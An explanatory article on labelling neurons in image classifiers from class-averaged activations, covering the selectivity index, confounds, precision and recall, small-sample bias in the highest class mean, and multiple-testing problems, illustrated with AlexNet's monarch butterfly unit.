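# Interpreting neurons from class-averaged activations: confounds, sample size and validation

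## How a neuron is labelled from class averages

Class averaging is a way of interpreting single neurons in an image network, a neural network that usually sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "car". A researcher runs many labelled pictures through the network, averages one neuron's output over the pictures in each class, and names the neuron after the class with the highest average, such as "dog neuron". The name can mislead because a high average for dogs may come from a few unusual pictures, or from the lawns that dogs tend to stand on. Even a sound average does not show what the network does with the neuron's output.

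The method comes from neuroscience, where recording how single nerve cells respond to a set of stimuli has long been the standard first step (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Selectivity Considered Harmful*). Recording is much easier in artificial networks, because a researcher can measure every neuron on as many pictures as computing time allows.

### From pictures to a name

An image network processes a picture in a series of layers. In some layers, each neuron outputs one number per picture. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the picture and outputs a number at every position. These numbers form a grid called a channel, or feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for both a single neuron and a whole channel, and most later work does the same. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan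 and Weng, 2025) extends the term to anything inside a network that turns an input into a single number.

To label a unit, a researcher first needs a probing dataset, the labelled images on which to record the unit's activations. Morcos and colleagues used the test set, which the network had not seen in training. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) started with about 1.3 million photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They kept only the 721,536 that their network classified correctly, so their averages describe how units respond to images the network gets right.

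The network then processes each image, and the researcher records the unit's activation, the number it outputs. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, which must be reduced to one. Morcos and colleagues average over all positions, as does *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which covers 50,000 images. Other researchers take the maximum instead, as Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) note in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Averaging favours features that fill the image, so the two methods can rank images differently. Suppose a channel with a grid of 49 positions outputs 9.8 at one position and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.2 and the maximum is 9.8. If the same channel outputs 1 at every position of a second image, averaging ranks the second image higher and the maximum ranks the first one higher.

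What remains is arithmetic. The class mean is the unit's average activation over the sampled images of one class, and the preferred class is the one with the highest class mean. Here is an invented unit with four classes and three images of each:

| Class | Activation on each image | Class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9, 6, 3 | 6 |
| Cat | 5, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Boat | 4, 2, 0 | 2 |
| Car | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

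The unit's preferred class is "dog". *Effects of Introducing Synaptic Scaling on Spiking Neural Network Learning* (2026) gives the same rule as a formula for a network with ten classes. The formula assigns each neuron the class whose training images produce its highest average firing rate.

The rule returns a name for nearly every unit, including one whose class means are 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. It can only return names on the list. If the unit above responds to fur and "fur" is not listed, the rule returns "dog" because the dogs in these pictures have more fur than the boats. Researchers apply the procedure mostly to hidden layers, which lie between the picture and the final answer. Leavitt and Morcos exclude the output layer from their analysis because training for classification makes its units class-selective by definition.

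### The class selectivity index

Since almost every unit gets a name, researchers want a number for how strong the preference is. Morcos and colleagues adapted one from systems neuroscience. Write H for the highest class mean and R for the average over the other classes. Then

class selectivity index = (H − R) / (H + R)

For the invented unit, H is 6 and R is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2, so the index is 4 / 8 = 0.5. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. An index of 0.5 means the highest class mean is three times the average of the rest, and an index of 0.9 means it is nineteen times that average. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten does not change the index, so researchers can compare units whose activations differ in scale. But adding a constant does change the index, even though the differences between class means stay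 the same. For example, adding 4 to the invented unit's activation on every image lowers its index to 0.25.

The score is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) state this condition in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* and record activations after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, a unit with H = 1 and R = −0.5 would score 3. For a unit that never fires, the denominator would be zero, so Ranadive and colleagues add a tiny constant to it, which makes the score 0.

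Other papers compute slightly different quantities under similar names, so their scores are not always comparable. Gale and colleagues call the index CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activation selectivity, and define R as the mean over all images outside the preferred class, which gives the same result when classes are equally large. If the probing dataset held six times as many cats as boats or cars, the invented unit would score 0.39 by their formula. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the highest mean with the average over all classes, including the preferred one, which gives 0.33 for the same unit. It also uses absolute values in the denominator to handle negative activations. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also has a "class selectivity index", but computes it from the labels of the images that activate a neuron most, not from class means.

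Morcos and colleagues note that a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low index. Suppose a unit outputs exactly 5 for every dog, 4.5 for every cat, 4 for every boat and 3.5 for every car. Its index is only 0.11, yet its output identifies the class of every picture. A low index is therefore not evidence that a unit is uninformative. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information, which counts a unit's ability to tell several classes apart, and reached similar conclusions. A high index can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how many of the dog images activate the unit (recall) or how many of the images that activate it show dogs (precision).

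Averages also make it hard to tell a broad preference from a narrow one. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a measure closely related to the index, the mean activation over images that contain a concept minus the mean over images that do not. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random and checked whether the score fell, as it should when the description has become too narrow. It fell for only about 60 percent of the units, against the 90 percent they required. The score can fail to fall because a random half of the dog pictures has roughly the same average as all of them, and when dogs are rare, moving the other half into the comparison group barely changes that group's average. In a dataset that lists breeds separately, a unit that responds to all dogs alike may be labelled with whichever breed happens to have a slightly higher average than the others.

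### What "dog neuron" can mean

A person who calls a unit a dog neuron may be making any of three claims:

- The unit responds more strongly to pictures of dogs, on average, than to pictures of other classes.
- The unit responds because of the dog, so that removing the dog and leaving the rest of the picture alone would lower the activation.
- The network uses the unit to recognise dogs.

Class means are direct evidence only for the claim about average response, and for some purposes that evidence is enough. In the spiking network mentioned above, the label serves as a voting rule, in which the most active neuron determines the predicted class. The rule is good if its predictions are accurate, regardless of what in the picture excites the neuron.

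People usually want a neuron's label to identify what causes it to respond, which can differ from what it responds to most on average. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example from medicine. A network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and researchers label one of its neurons "lung opacity", the clouding that pneumonia produces. But the neuron actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If that hospital sees more pneumonia patients than others do, the neuron will respond more, on average, to X-rays with clouded lungs. The label would then be correct about the average but would still mislead a doctor who relied on it.

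Whether the network uses the unit is a separate question. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations, which describe which inputs activate a unit, from output-based ones, which describe how changing the unit's activation alters the network's output. They regard these as different problems that may need different methods. A unit's average response and the cause of that response both concern how the picture affects the unit, whereas use concerns how the unit affects the network's answer, which class means do not measure. Morcos and colleagues found, for instance, that a unit's class selectivity index was a poor predictor of how much switching the unit off harmed the network's performance.

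In *Mammo-SAE*, a study of breast X-rays, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's output as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each of the 16,384 numbers on the list is treated here as a unit. Nakka averaged each unit over all positions and training images, separately for images with and without suspicious calcification (small calcium deposits that can signal cancer), then ranked the units by their mean on the images with it. One of the ten highest, number 15699, was active in both classes and responded to a patch of background. This is partly a fault of the ranking, which uses the mean from only one class, so a unit that is active on everything can rank highly. Comparing the two class means would have revealed the problem.

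To find out what the units responded to, Nakka compared heatmaps of their activity with the regions that annotators had marked, and reports that seven of the ten were strongly active inside the marked calcification. But when Nakka drew boxes around each unit's strongest responses and scored how well they matched the annotators' boxes on a scale from 0 to 1, the ten units scored only between 0.005 and 0.278. To test whether the network used the top-ranked units, Nakka set them to zero, and the network's ability to separate the classes fell sharply once more than ten were off. This is decent evidence that the group matters, but it does not settle whether unit 15699 does, because Nakka switched units off together and being active in both classes does not prove influence.

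Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses class means only as a heuristic for finding candidates. Flovik ranks the units of a sparse autoencoder by the size of their class means, then looks at what activates the highest-ranked units and edits the network's weights to see whether predictions change. The class means only have to produce a good shortlist, because the later checks provide the evidence.

### Chance error and confounding

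A misleading label can come from two quite different kinds of error, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

Chance error arises because a researcher measures only a sample of the possible pictures. Suppose a unit's activations on dog pictures have a standard deviation of 4. The mean of 16 randomly chosen dog pictures will typically miss the true mean by about 1, which is 4 divided by the square root of 16. With 1,600 pictures, the typical miss is 0.1. If the true means for dogs and cats are equal, one class will still have a higher mean in a small sample, and the unit will be labelled with that class by chance. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures. Yan and colleagues derived the same rate for several other scores that researchers use to match units with concepts, and their simulations agreed with it. The error in a class mean depends on the number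 of images in that class, so it can be large for a rare class even in a probing dataset of 10,000 pictures, which may include only ten of that class.

The other kind of error is confounding. A confound is a property that occurs more often with a class and itself affects the unit's activation. For example, a unit might respond only to grass, with an activation of 6 when a picture contains grass and 1 when it doesn't. If 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures contain grass, the class mean is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 for dogs and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for cats. The unit therefore looks like a dog neuron, even though it responds only to grass. Collecting more pictures from the same source will only bring the measured means closer to 5 and 2 and make the researcher more confident in the wrong label.

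Chance error can make the claim about average response false, whereas confounding leaves that claim true for the pictures at hand but undermines the inference from "responds more to dogs" to "responds because of the dog". The two are easy to confuse. Yan and colleagues open with the neuron that responds to hospital markings, an example of confounding, but the guarantee they prove concerns chance error. With enough randomly drawn images, the measured match between neuron and concept will be close to the true match in the population those images come from. If markings and clouded lungs occur together in that population, the true match between the neuron and clouded lungs is also high, so exposing the false label requires X-rays that show markings or clouded lungs alone.

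## What the average hides about individual images

A class mean reduces many activations to one number, so very different sets of activations can have the same mean. Suppose a probing dataset contains 100 pictures of dogs. One unit outputs 5 for every dog. Another outputs 50 for ten of the dogs and 0 for the other ninety. Both have a class mean of 5 for dogs, but most people would call only the first one a dog neuron.

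Responses to the other 900 pictures can differ in the same way. Here are three invented units with the same class mean for dogs, the same average over everything else, and therefore the same selectivity index, 0.67:

| Unit | Activation on 100 dogs | Activation on 900 other pictures | Mean, dogs | Mean, others | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 on all | 1 on all | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
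| Sparse | 50 on 10, 0 on 90 | 1 on all | 5 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Mixed | 50 on 10, 0 on 90 | 50 on 18, 0 on 882 | 5 | 1 | 36% | 10% |

The last two columns use a threshold of 3. Precision is the share of pictures above the threshold that show dogs, and recall is the share of dog pictures that are above it. The mixed unit exceeds the threshold on 28 pictures, and 10 of them show dogs, so its precision is 36 percent. The sparse unit is at 0 for 90 of the 100 dog pictures and at 1 for every non-dog picture, so a typical dog activates it less than a typical cat does, even though its average for dogs is five times as high.

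Gale and colleagues constructed a more extreme, hypothetical case, in which a unit outputs 0 for every picture except one. That unit gets the maximum index of 1 for the picture's class, the same as a unit that responds strongly to the whole class and to nothing else. They also constructed the reverse case, in which the pictures that activate a unit most all come from one class but its index is only 0.06.

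### Several measures on the same units

Their 2020 paper also tested how much this matters in a real network, the 2012 network AlexNet. They recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers on the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. For each unit, they computed the selectivity index and several measures based on individual images.

One measure was precision on the 60 images that activated the unit most. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of those images showed the same kind of object. Another measure was recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from outside the class does. A unit that scores 1 separates its class completely from all other images.

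The measures gave very different results. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 recorded units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for a unit with an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. At least one picture of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92 percent of the monarch pictures did. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 on its top 100 images.

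Much of the gap arises because many units output 0 for most images. The average over the other classes is then close to 0, so a class can reach a high index without supplying many of the strongest activations. Several classes can do this for the same unit. In the last hidden layer, the index averaged 0.848 for the preferred class and 0.831 for the runner-up. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan", with 14 percent of them.

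The name given to a unit could also depend on the method used to interpret it. Gale and colleagues generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible and asked volunteers what the images had in common. For one convolutional unit, the volunteers answered "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its mean activation was highest for the class "monitor".

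### The monarch butterfly unit

The unit that Gale and colleagues describe most fully, fc6.1199, looks highly selective for monarch butterflies by the usual measures. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Its selectivity index was about 0.92, which means its average activation for monarchs was about 24 times its average for everything else.

But the dataset contained 1,241 monarch images, and only those 59 were above the top-60 threshold, a recall of 5 percent. Activations for monarchs ranged from 0 to 95, the unit's maximum, with a mean of 39. Seventy-two monarch images (5.8 percent) did not activate the unit at all.

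A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in more of everything else. To choose the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of images from other classes that stay below the threshold. Informedness is therefore recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of those images that exceed the threshold. A unit that responds to every image or at random scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1. At its best threshold, fc6.1199 scored 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

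### Why rare classes produce so many false alarms

A unit can have high informedness but very low precision because monarchs are so rare. They make up 1,241 of the 721,536 images, or one in 581. A unit that responds to just 1 percent of the other 720,300 or so images produces about 7,200 false alarms. Even if it also responds to every monarch, at least 85 percent of the images that activate it show something else. For hits to outnumber false alarms, the unit would have to respond to fewer than 0.17 percent of the other images.

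The published numbers also put upper limits on the recall and false-positive rate of fc6.1199. Any threshold above 0 misses the 72 monarchs that produced no activation, so recall is at most 94.2 percent. With an informedness of 0.82, the false-positive rate is then at most 12.2 percent. At these limits, there would be about 88,000 false alarms and about 1,170 hits, so at most 98.7 percent of the activating images are not monarchs. Gale and colleagues give a figure of over 99 percent, but the difference is too small to affect their argument.

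They call that figure a false-alarm rate, which is confusing because they also define the false-alarm rate as the share of other images above the threshold, or the false-positive rate. By that definition, the rate for fc6.1199 is at most 12 percent. The two percentages are far apart because precision, unlike the false-positive rate, depends on how common the class is. In a dataset with as many monarchs as other images, a unit with 94 percent recall and a 12 percent false-positive rate would have about 89 percent precision.

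Informedness also ignores how common the class is. It weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate equally, so in this dataset catching 12 more monarchs offsets wrongly including 7,200 more images of other things. When the class is rare, a threshold chosen this way can easily admit a very large number of other images, and the 99 percent figure partly reflects that choice of threshold.

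Stricter thresholds give a fairer test, and fc6.1199 does poorly on that too. Of its top 100 images, 95 were monarchs, a precision of 0.95, but those are only 8 percent of the class.

### Does AlexNet have object detectors?

Gale and colleagues conclude that image-classification networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that the word "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in pictures of monarchs than in others. The unit therefore carries information about monarchs, but it is a mistake to treat the class name as a description of what it responds to.

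They suggest that a unit might reasonably count as a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. That standard is demanding with a thousand classes, and a network can work well without any hidden unit that meets it, because later layers combine many units. With 94 percent recall and a 12 percent false-positive rate, a monarch is nearly eight times as likely as another image to exceed the threshold. Four such units, if their errors were independent, would turn odds of 1 to 580 into about 6 to 1 in favour of a monarch. Errors in real units are unlikely to be independent, so the true gain would be smaller, but combining weak evidence from several units can still help identify the class.

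Complete separation can be achieved. In small recurrent networks, which process items in sequence, earlier researchers found units that responded more to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it.

The evidence from other image networks is thinner. In VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, Gale and colleagues examined only units that another method, Network Dissection, had labelled as bus detectors because the regions where they were active overlapped with buses that annotators had marked. The test set held 300 buses among 100,000 images. Every unit had a higher average for buses than for other images, but the top images varied a great deal:

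| Unit | Mean, buses | Mean, other images | Selectivity index | Buses among top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One VGG-16 unit | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 53 |
| One GoogLeNet unit | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0 |

The GoogLeNet unit responded three times as strongly to buses on average, but none of the hundred images that activated it most showed a bus. The warning therefore also applies to two more networks, though these cases are too few to show how selective units are in image networks generally. The AlexNet results may even overstate the units' selectivity, since Gale and colleagues left out the pictures that the network failed to recognise.

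### What the exceptions have in common

If fc6.1199 responds to a feature that monarchs share with other things, the other images that activate it are clues to what the feature is. Similarly, some regions of the monkey brain respond more strongly on average to faces or bodies than to objects, yet certain objects activate them too. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) used recordings from body-selective regions of two macaques to investigate why.

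The experimenters first showed the monkeys 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in various poses. For each recording site, they used only these body pictures to fit a model that predicted the response from features computed by an image network. They then used the models to help choose test objects from a set of 6,857, including the objects with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and recorded the real responses to them.

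The predictions correlated significantly with the recorded responses at 93.7 percent of the sites in one region and 95.3 percent in the other. Because the models had learned only from bodies, this suggests that some of the same features drive the responses to bodies and to objects. To identify these features, Lappe and colleagues paired each strongly activating object with a similar body picture that also activated the site, and highlighted what the two shared. Long parts of objects often matched arms or shoulders, and other parts matched tails, heads or torsos. Most of the objects they display activated the site more than the average body did.

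There is good evidence for shared features, but they don't fully explain any single neuron's responses. A significant correlation can still be weak, and choosing objects with extreme predictions tends to make it larger than it would be for randomly chosen objects. Some objects that produced strong responses shared no visible feature with the most effective bodies. Lappe and colleagues think that either the body pictures lacked the relevant feature or the model failed to capture it. Each recording also combined the activity of several neurons, so a site's mixed preferences could partly come from different cells.

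### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Sometimes the exceptions show only that the label has the wrong scope. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and the unit responds to the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels score as follows:

| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
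|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Overlap, usually called intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

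People often judge a label by a unit's top images, which amounts to measuring precision alone. For a unit that responds to pets, precision alone cannot separate the label "pet" from "animal". If every top image shows an animal, the label "animal" looks perfect, however many animals leave the unit inactive. Recall alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog", because the recall of "dog" ignores the unit's responses to other pets.

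Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The missing-labels test removes a concept's label from a random half of the images that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. A sound measure should give the altered labels a lower score in both tests. A measure passed only if its score fell for more than 90 percent of units in each test, both for real units from vision and language networks and for simulated units that matched a concept exactly.

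Of 18 measures, five passed:

- **Correlation** between the label and the activation
- **Cosine similarity**, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first
- **F1 score**, which combines precision and recall
- **Intersection over union**
- **Area under the precision-recall curve**, which combines the two over many thresholds

Precision on the most active images failed the extra-labels test for every unit, because its score never fell. The difference between class means passed that test but failed the missing-labels test. Accuracy, the share of images on which label and unit agree, failed both. When a concept is rare, most images neither have the label nor activate the unit, and these images count as agreements and dominate the score. The tests alter labels at random, but the results were much the same when Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader and narrower categories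 from ImageNet.

Correlation does well because it takes account of how much the individual activations vary. When each image either has a label or lacks it,

correlation = (H − R) × √(p(1 − p)) / s

where H and R are now the average activations on images with and without the label, p is the share of images with the label, and s is the standard deviation of the unit's activation over the whole dataset. For the even, sparse and mixed units at the start, H − R is 4 and p is 0.1. Their standard deviations are 1.2, 4.9 and 8.2, so their correlations with "dog" are 1.00, 0.25 and 0.15. The selectivity index was 0.67 for all three.

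The formula also shows why correlation passes both tests. If a unit perfectly matches a rare concept, removing half of the labels halves p but hardly changes H − R, so the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71. Doubling the number of labels by labeling random images doubles p but halves H − R, so the correlation again falls to about 0.71.

In a separate comparison on units whose concepts were already known, correlation was also the best of the measures at scoring the right concept above wrong ones. Most of those units came from output layers, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently. They also treat their two tests as a minimum requirement. For instance, cosine similarity passed both but did very badly once they added a constant to every activation. Correlation doesn't have that weakness, but its value depends on how common the class is, so a researcher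 cannot simply compare it across datasets. It also doesn't protect against confounding.

### The cost of labelling every image

Measuring correlation over all images requires a label for every image. ImageNet comes with class labels, but a researcher who suspects that a unit responds to fur has to find out which images show fur. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that paying three people to check every image for one unit and one label would cost about $600.

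Checking only the most active images plus an equal number of random ones takes less labeling. But correlation then fails the extra-labels test, because the sample contains so many top images that correlation behaves like precision. The crowdsourcing study avoids this problem by sampling the most informative images more often and giving each of them less weight in the calculation. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for a similar error.

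Rater mistakes matter for the same reason that false alarms did for the butterfly unit. The raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If 10 of 10,000 images contain a concept, raters with that error rate would wrongly label about 1,300 images as containing it and correctly label only about 9. The study therefore combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in it, which cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

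The researchers used these methods to compare several ways of labelling units in two vision models. The best descriptions overall were weighted sums of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This fits the near-ties that Gale and colleagues found between a unit's top two classes, where a single class name leaves out a lot.

### What to plot beside a class mean

The most direct remedy is to plot every image. Gale and colleagues use jitterplots, which show each image as a point. The horizontal position is the unit's activation, and the height is arbitrary so that the points don't cover each other. If the preferred class is in a different colour, a reader can see whether it stands apart from the other images or is mixed in with them.

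The preferred class and all other images should have separate histograms, placed side by side, each with its own vertical scale. On a shared scale, the bars for 1,241 monarch images would be too short to see beside those for 720,000 other images. Stating the share of images with an activation of exactly 0 also helps, since a tall bar there can hide the rest of the distribution. For fc6.1199, that share was about 83 percent of the whole dataset.

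Plotting precision against recall over a range of thresholds prevents a researcher from choosing the one threshold that makes a unit look good. The plot should include the number of images in the class, because precision cannot be interpreted without it. Researchers should also report the next-highest class means alongside the highest, so that readers can see near-ties such as maypole and chainsaw.

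Example images should cover the unit's whole range of activation. For fc6.1199, Gale and colleagues show images that produce no activation, average activation and maximum activation. The most useful addition is a row of the images from outside the preferred class that activate the unit most. If these share a visible feature, such as a wing-like pattern, that feature is a better candidate label for the unit than the class name.

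## How small samples create apparent preferences

A plot of every image shows how a unit responded to one probing dataset. A different set of images from the same source would give different class means. When each class has few images, a unit with no preference can seem to have a clear one. The size of this false preference depends on the number of images per class, the number of classes and how much the unit's activation varies between images.

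### Why the highest class mean is too high

Suppose a unit has the same true mean activation, m, for every class, and a standard deviation of s within each class. Its mean activation over n randomly chosen pictures from a class then has a standard error of s/√n, which is roughly how far that mean will typically be from m. Some class means will be above m by chance and others below it. A researcher who names the unit after the class with the highest mean is therefore naming it after an apparent preference that arose by chance.

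If the class means follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation when n is large, then for K classes

expected highest class mean = m + e(K) × s/√n

Here e(K) is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cook, on his mathematics blog, gives the integral for it:

e(K) = K × ∫ x × Φ(x)^(K−1) × φ(x) dx

The term φ(x) is the density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral averages x over all the ways in which one draw can land at x while the other K − 1 fall below it. Its value grows slowly with the number of classes:

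| Number of classes | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the highest class mean, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) proved that the highest of several sample means is, on average, at least as large as the highest true mean. The two are equal only if the classes with the highest true mean always have the highest sample mean. For K equal true means with equal standard errors, a bound that van Hasselt cites limits the excess to √(K − 1) standard errors, which is 3 for ten classes and about 32 for a thousand. Only very skewed distributions come near that limit, but some units have very skewed activations.

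The highest class average overestimates the highest true mean most when all the true means are equal, so the bias is largest for units with no class preference. With two classes, the expected excess is 0.56 standard errors when the true means are equal and 0.05 when they are two standard errors apart, because the class with the lower true mean then rarely has the higher average.

When classes differ in size, an apparent preference for a rare class is more likely to be luck. Suppose nine classes have 1,000 pictures each and a tenth has only 10. The small class's mean has a standard error ten times as large as the others, so when the unit has no preference, the small class will have the highest mean about 44 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if all classes were the same size.

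### The effect on the selectivity index

The class selectivity index is (H − R) / (H + R), where H is the highest class mean and R is the average over the other classes. Chance raises H and slightly lowers R, because R excludes the class that chance raised most. Both changes increase the index.

Suppose m and s are both 1, so the unit's standard deviation equals its mean. With 10 classes of 10 pictures, the standard error is 1/√10 = 0.316, and the expected highest mean is 1 + 1.54 × 0.316 = 1.49. The ten class means still average 1, so the other nine average about 0.95. The index is then about (1.49 − 0.95) / (1.49 + 0.95) = 0.22, although its true value is 0.

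| Classes | Pictures per class | Total pictures | Standard error | H | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.316 | 1.49 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 0.141 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The last row has five times as many images as the row above it, but its index is about seven times as high, mainly because each class mean is calculated from only fifty images. The last row has the same number of classes and images per class as the ImageNet validation set, which many researchers use as a probing dataset.

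### Why rarely active units fare worse

The false index depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is large for units that output 0 for most pictures. Suppose a unit outputs a fixed positive number for a share q of the pictures in every class and 0 for the rest. The ratio is then √((1 − q)/q), which is 1 for a unit active on half of all pictures, 3 for one active on 10 percent and about 10 for one active on 1 percent.

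For such a unit, the class mean depends only on how many pictures in the class activate it, so the binomial distribution gives the expected index without the normal approximation. With 1,000 classes of 50 pictures, the results are:

| Share of pictures that activate the unit | Average number per class | Typical number in the preferred class | Index, normal approximation | Index, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
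| 50% | 25 | 36 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 5 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The unit in the bottom row has no preference, but it will typically score about 0.77 and be labeled on the basis of four pictures. The normal approximation understates the problem here because the number of active pictures per class has a skewed distribution.

With 1,000 classes, reducing the false index to 0.05 would require about 950 pictures per class for a unit active on half of all pictures, and about 94,000 per class for a unit active on 1 percent.

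But chance does not explain every high index. Gale and colleagues had about 720 pictures per class on average, enough that a unit active on 1 percent of pictures would score only about 0.4 by chance. The average index in AlexNet's last hidden layer was 0.848, far above that, so most of those units probably had real differences between their class means, even though they were poor detectors. The same average from 50 pictures per class would be much weaker evidence of such differences.

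### Picking the most striking of many units

Researchers often score a whole layer and describe the highest-scoring units, and they rarely examine one unit chosen in advance. Picking units by score adds another round of selection to the choice of class.

If a layer has 2,000 units like the earlier one with 10 classes of 10 pictures, their average index will be about 0.22. The highest index will be about 0.46, which would look like a discovery in a paper because it means that the unit's average activation for its preferred class is 2.7 times its average for the other classes.

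If the researcher tests the unit on 100 new pictures and keeps the same preferred class, its expected index is about 0, because the luck that raised the first score does not carry over to the new pictures. If the researcher instead picks the preferred class again from the new pictures, the expected index is 0.22, because some class is again likely to score high by chance. A fair retest therefore has to fix both the unit and the class before measuring.

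The same thing happens whenever people choose the best of several noisy estimates. Smith and Winkler studied it in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. Van Hasselt gives a machine learning example in which researchers tried various settings of a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50 percent. The best result gave an estimate of 41.7 percent.

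Units with real preferences also tend to score lower on new pictures if their measured index was high. Suppose the indices in a layer average 0.4, and chance accounts for half of the variance between units. If both the real differences and the chance errors are roughly normal, a unit measured at 0.8 has an expected index of about 0.6 on new pictures. The bias from choosing its class would lower this estimate further.

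A researcher can remove the bias for the chosen unit by choosing the class on one half of the pictures and measuring its mean on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of that class's true mean, but not of the highest true mean, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong class. Van Hasselt explains that no estimator of the highest true mean is unbiased in general. This matters little for labelling a unit, since the researcher wants to know about the class in the label.

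### How many false findings to expect

A significance test limits how often a unit with no preference passes by chance, but the number of false positives still grows with the number of units tested. If none of M units has a preference, the expected number that pass at significance level α is M × α. For the 5,210 units that Gale and colleagues recorded, that would be about 52 at the 1 percent level and 260 at the 5 percent level. If 300 of those units passed at the 5 percent level, that would be only about 40 more than expected by chance.

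That calculation assumes the test accounts for the choice of class, as a permutation test can. A common mistake is to find the class with the highest mean and then test it against the rest as if it had been the only candidate. With ten classes and a 1 percent threshold, the chance that at least one class passes is about 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. The expected number of false findings among 5,210 units rises from 52 to about 500.

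Units in the same layer often respond to similar things, so their errors are correlated. This does not change the expected number of false findings, but it makes the actual number less predictable. One odd picture could push dozens of units over the threshold at once. This matters when the finding itself is how many units are selective, as in studies of units that seem to prefer a particular number of objects.

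### A guarantee that covers every candidate label

The same problem arises for scores that compare a unit with a list of candidate labels. The highest-scoring label may rank first by chance, and this is more likely with a longer list. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how misleading this can be.

For any one label, let r(δ) be a margin of error that the measured score stays within with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, the measured score is within r(0.05) of its true value at least 95 percent of the time. Theorem 3.1 shows that, for a list of C labels, all the measured scores are within r(δ/C) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

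The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each label has at most a δ/C chance of missing its margin, so the chance that any of them does is at most C × δ/C = δ. The labels do not have to be independent, so "dog" and "retriever" can both be on the list. The theorem requires that the list be finite and that the pictures be drawn independently from the population of interest.

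If every score is within r(δ/C) of its true value, the winning label's true score is at most 2r(δ/C) below the best true score on the list. The factor of two is there because the winner's score may be too high by r(δ/C) while the best label's score is too low by the same amount.

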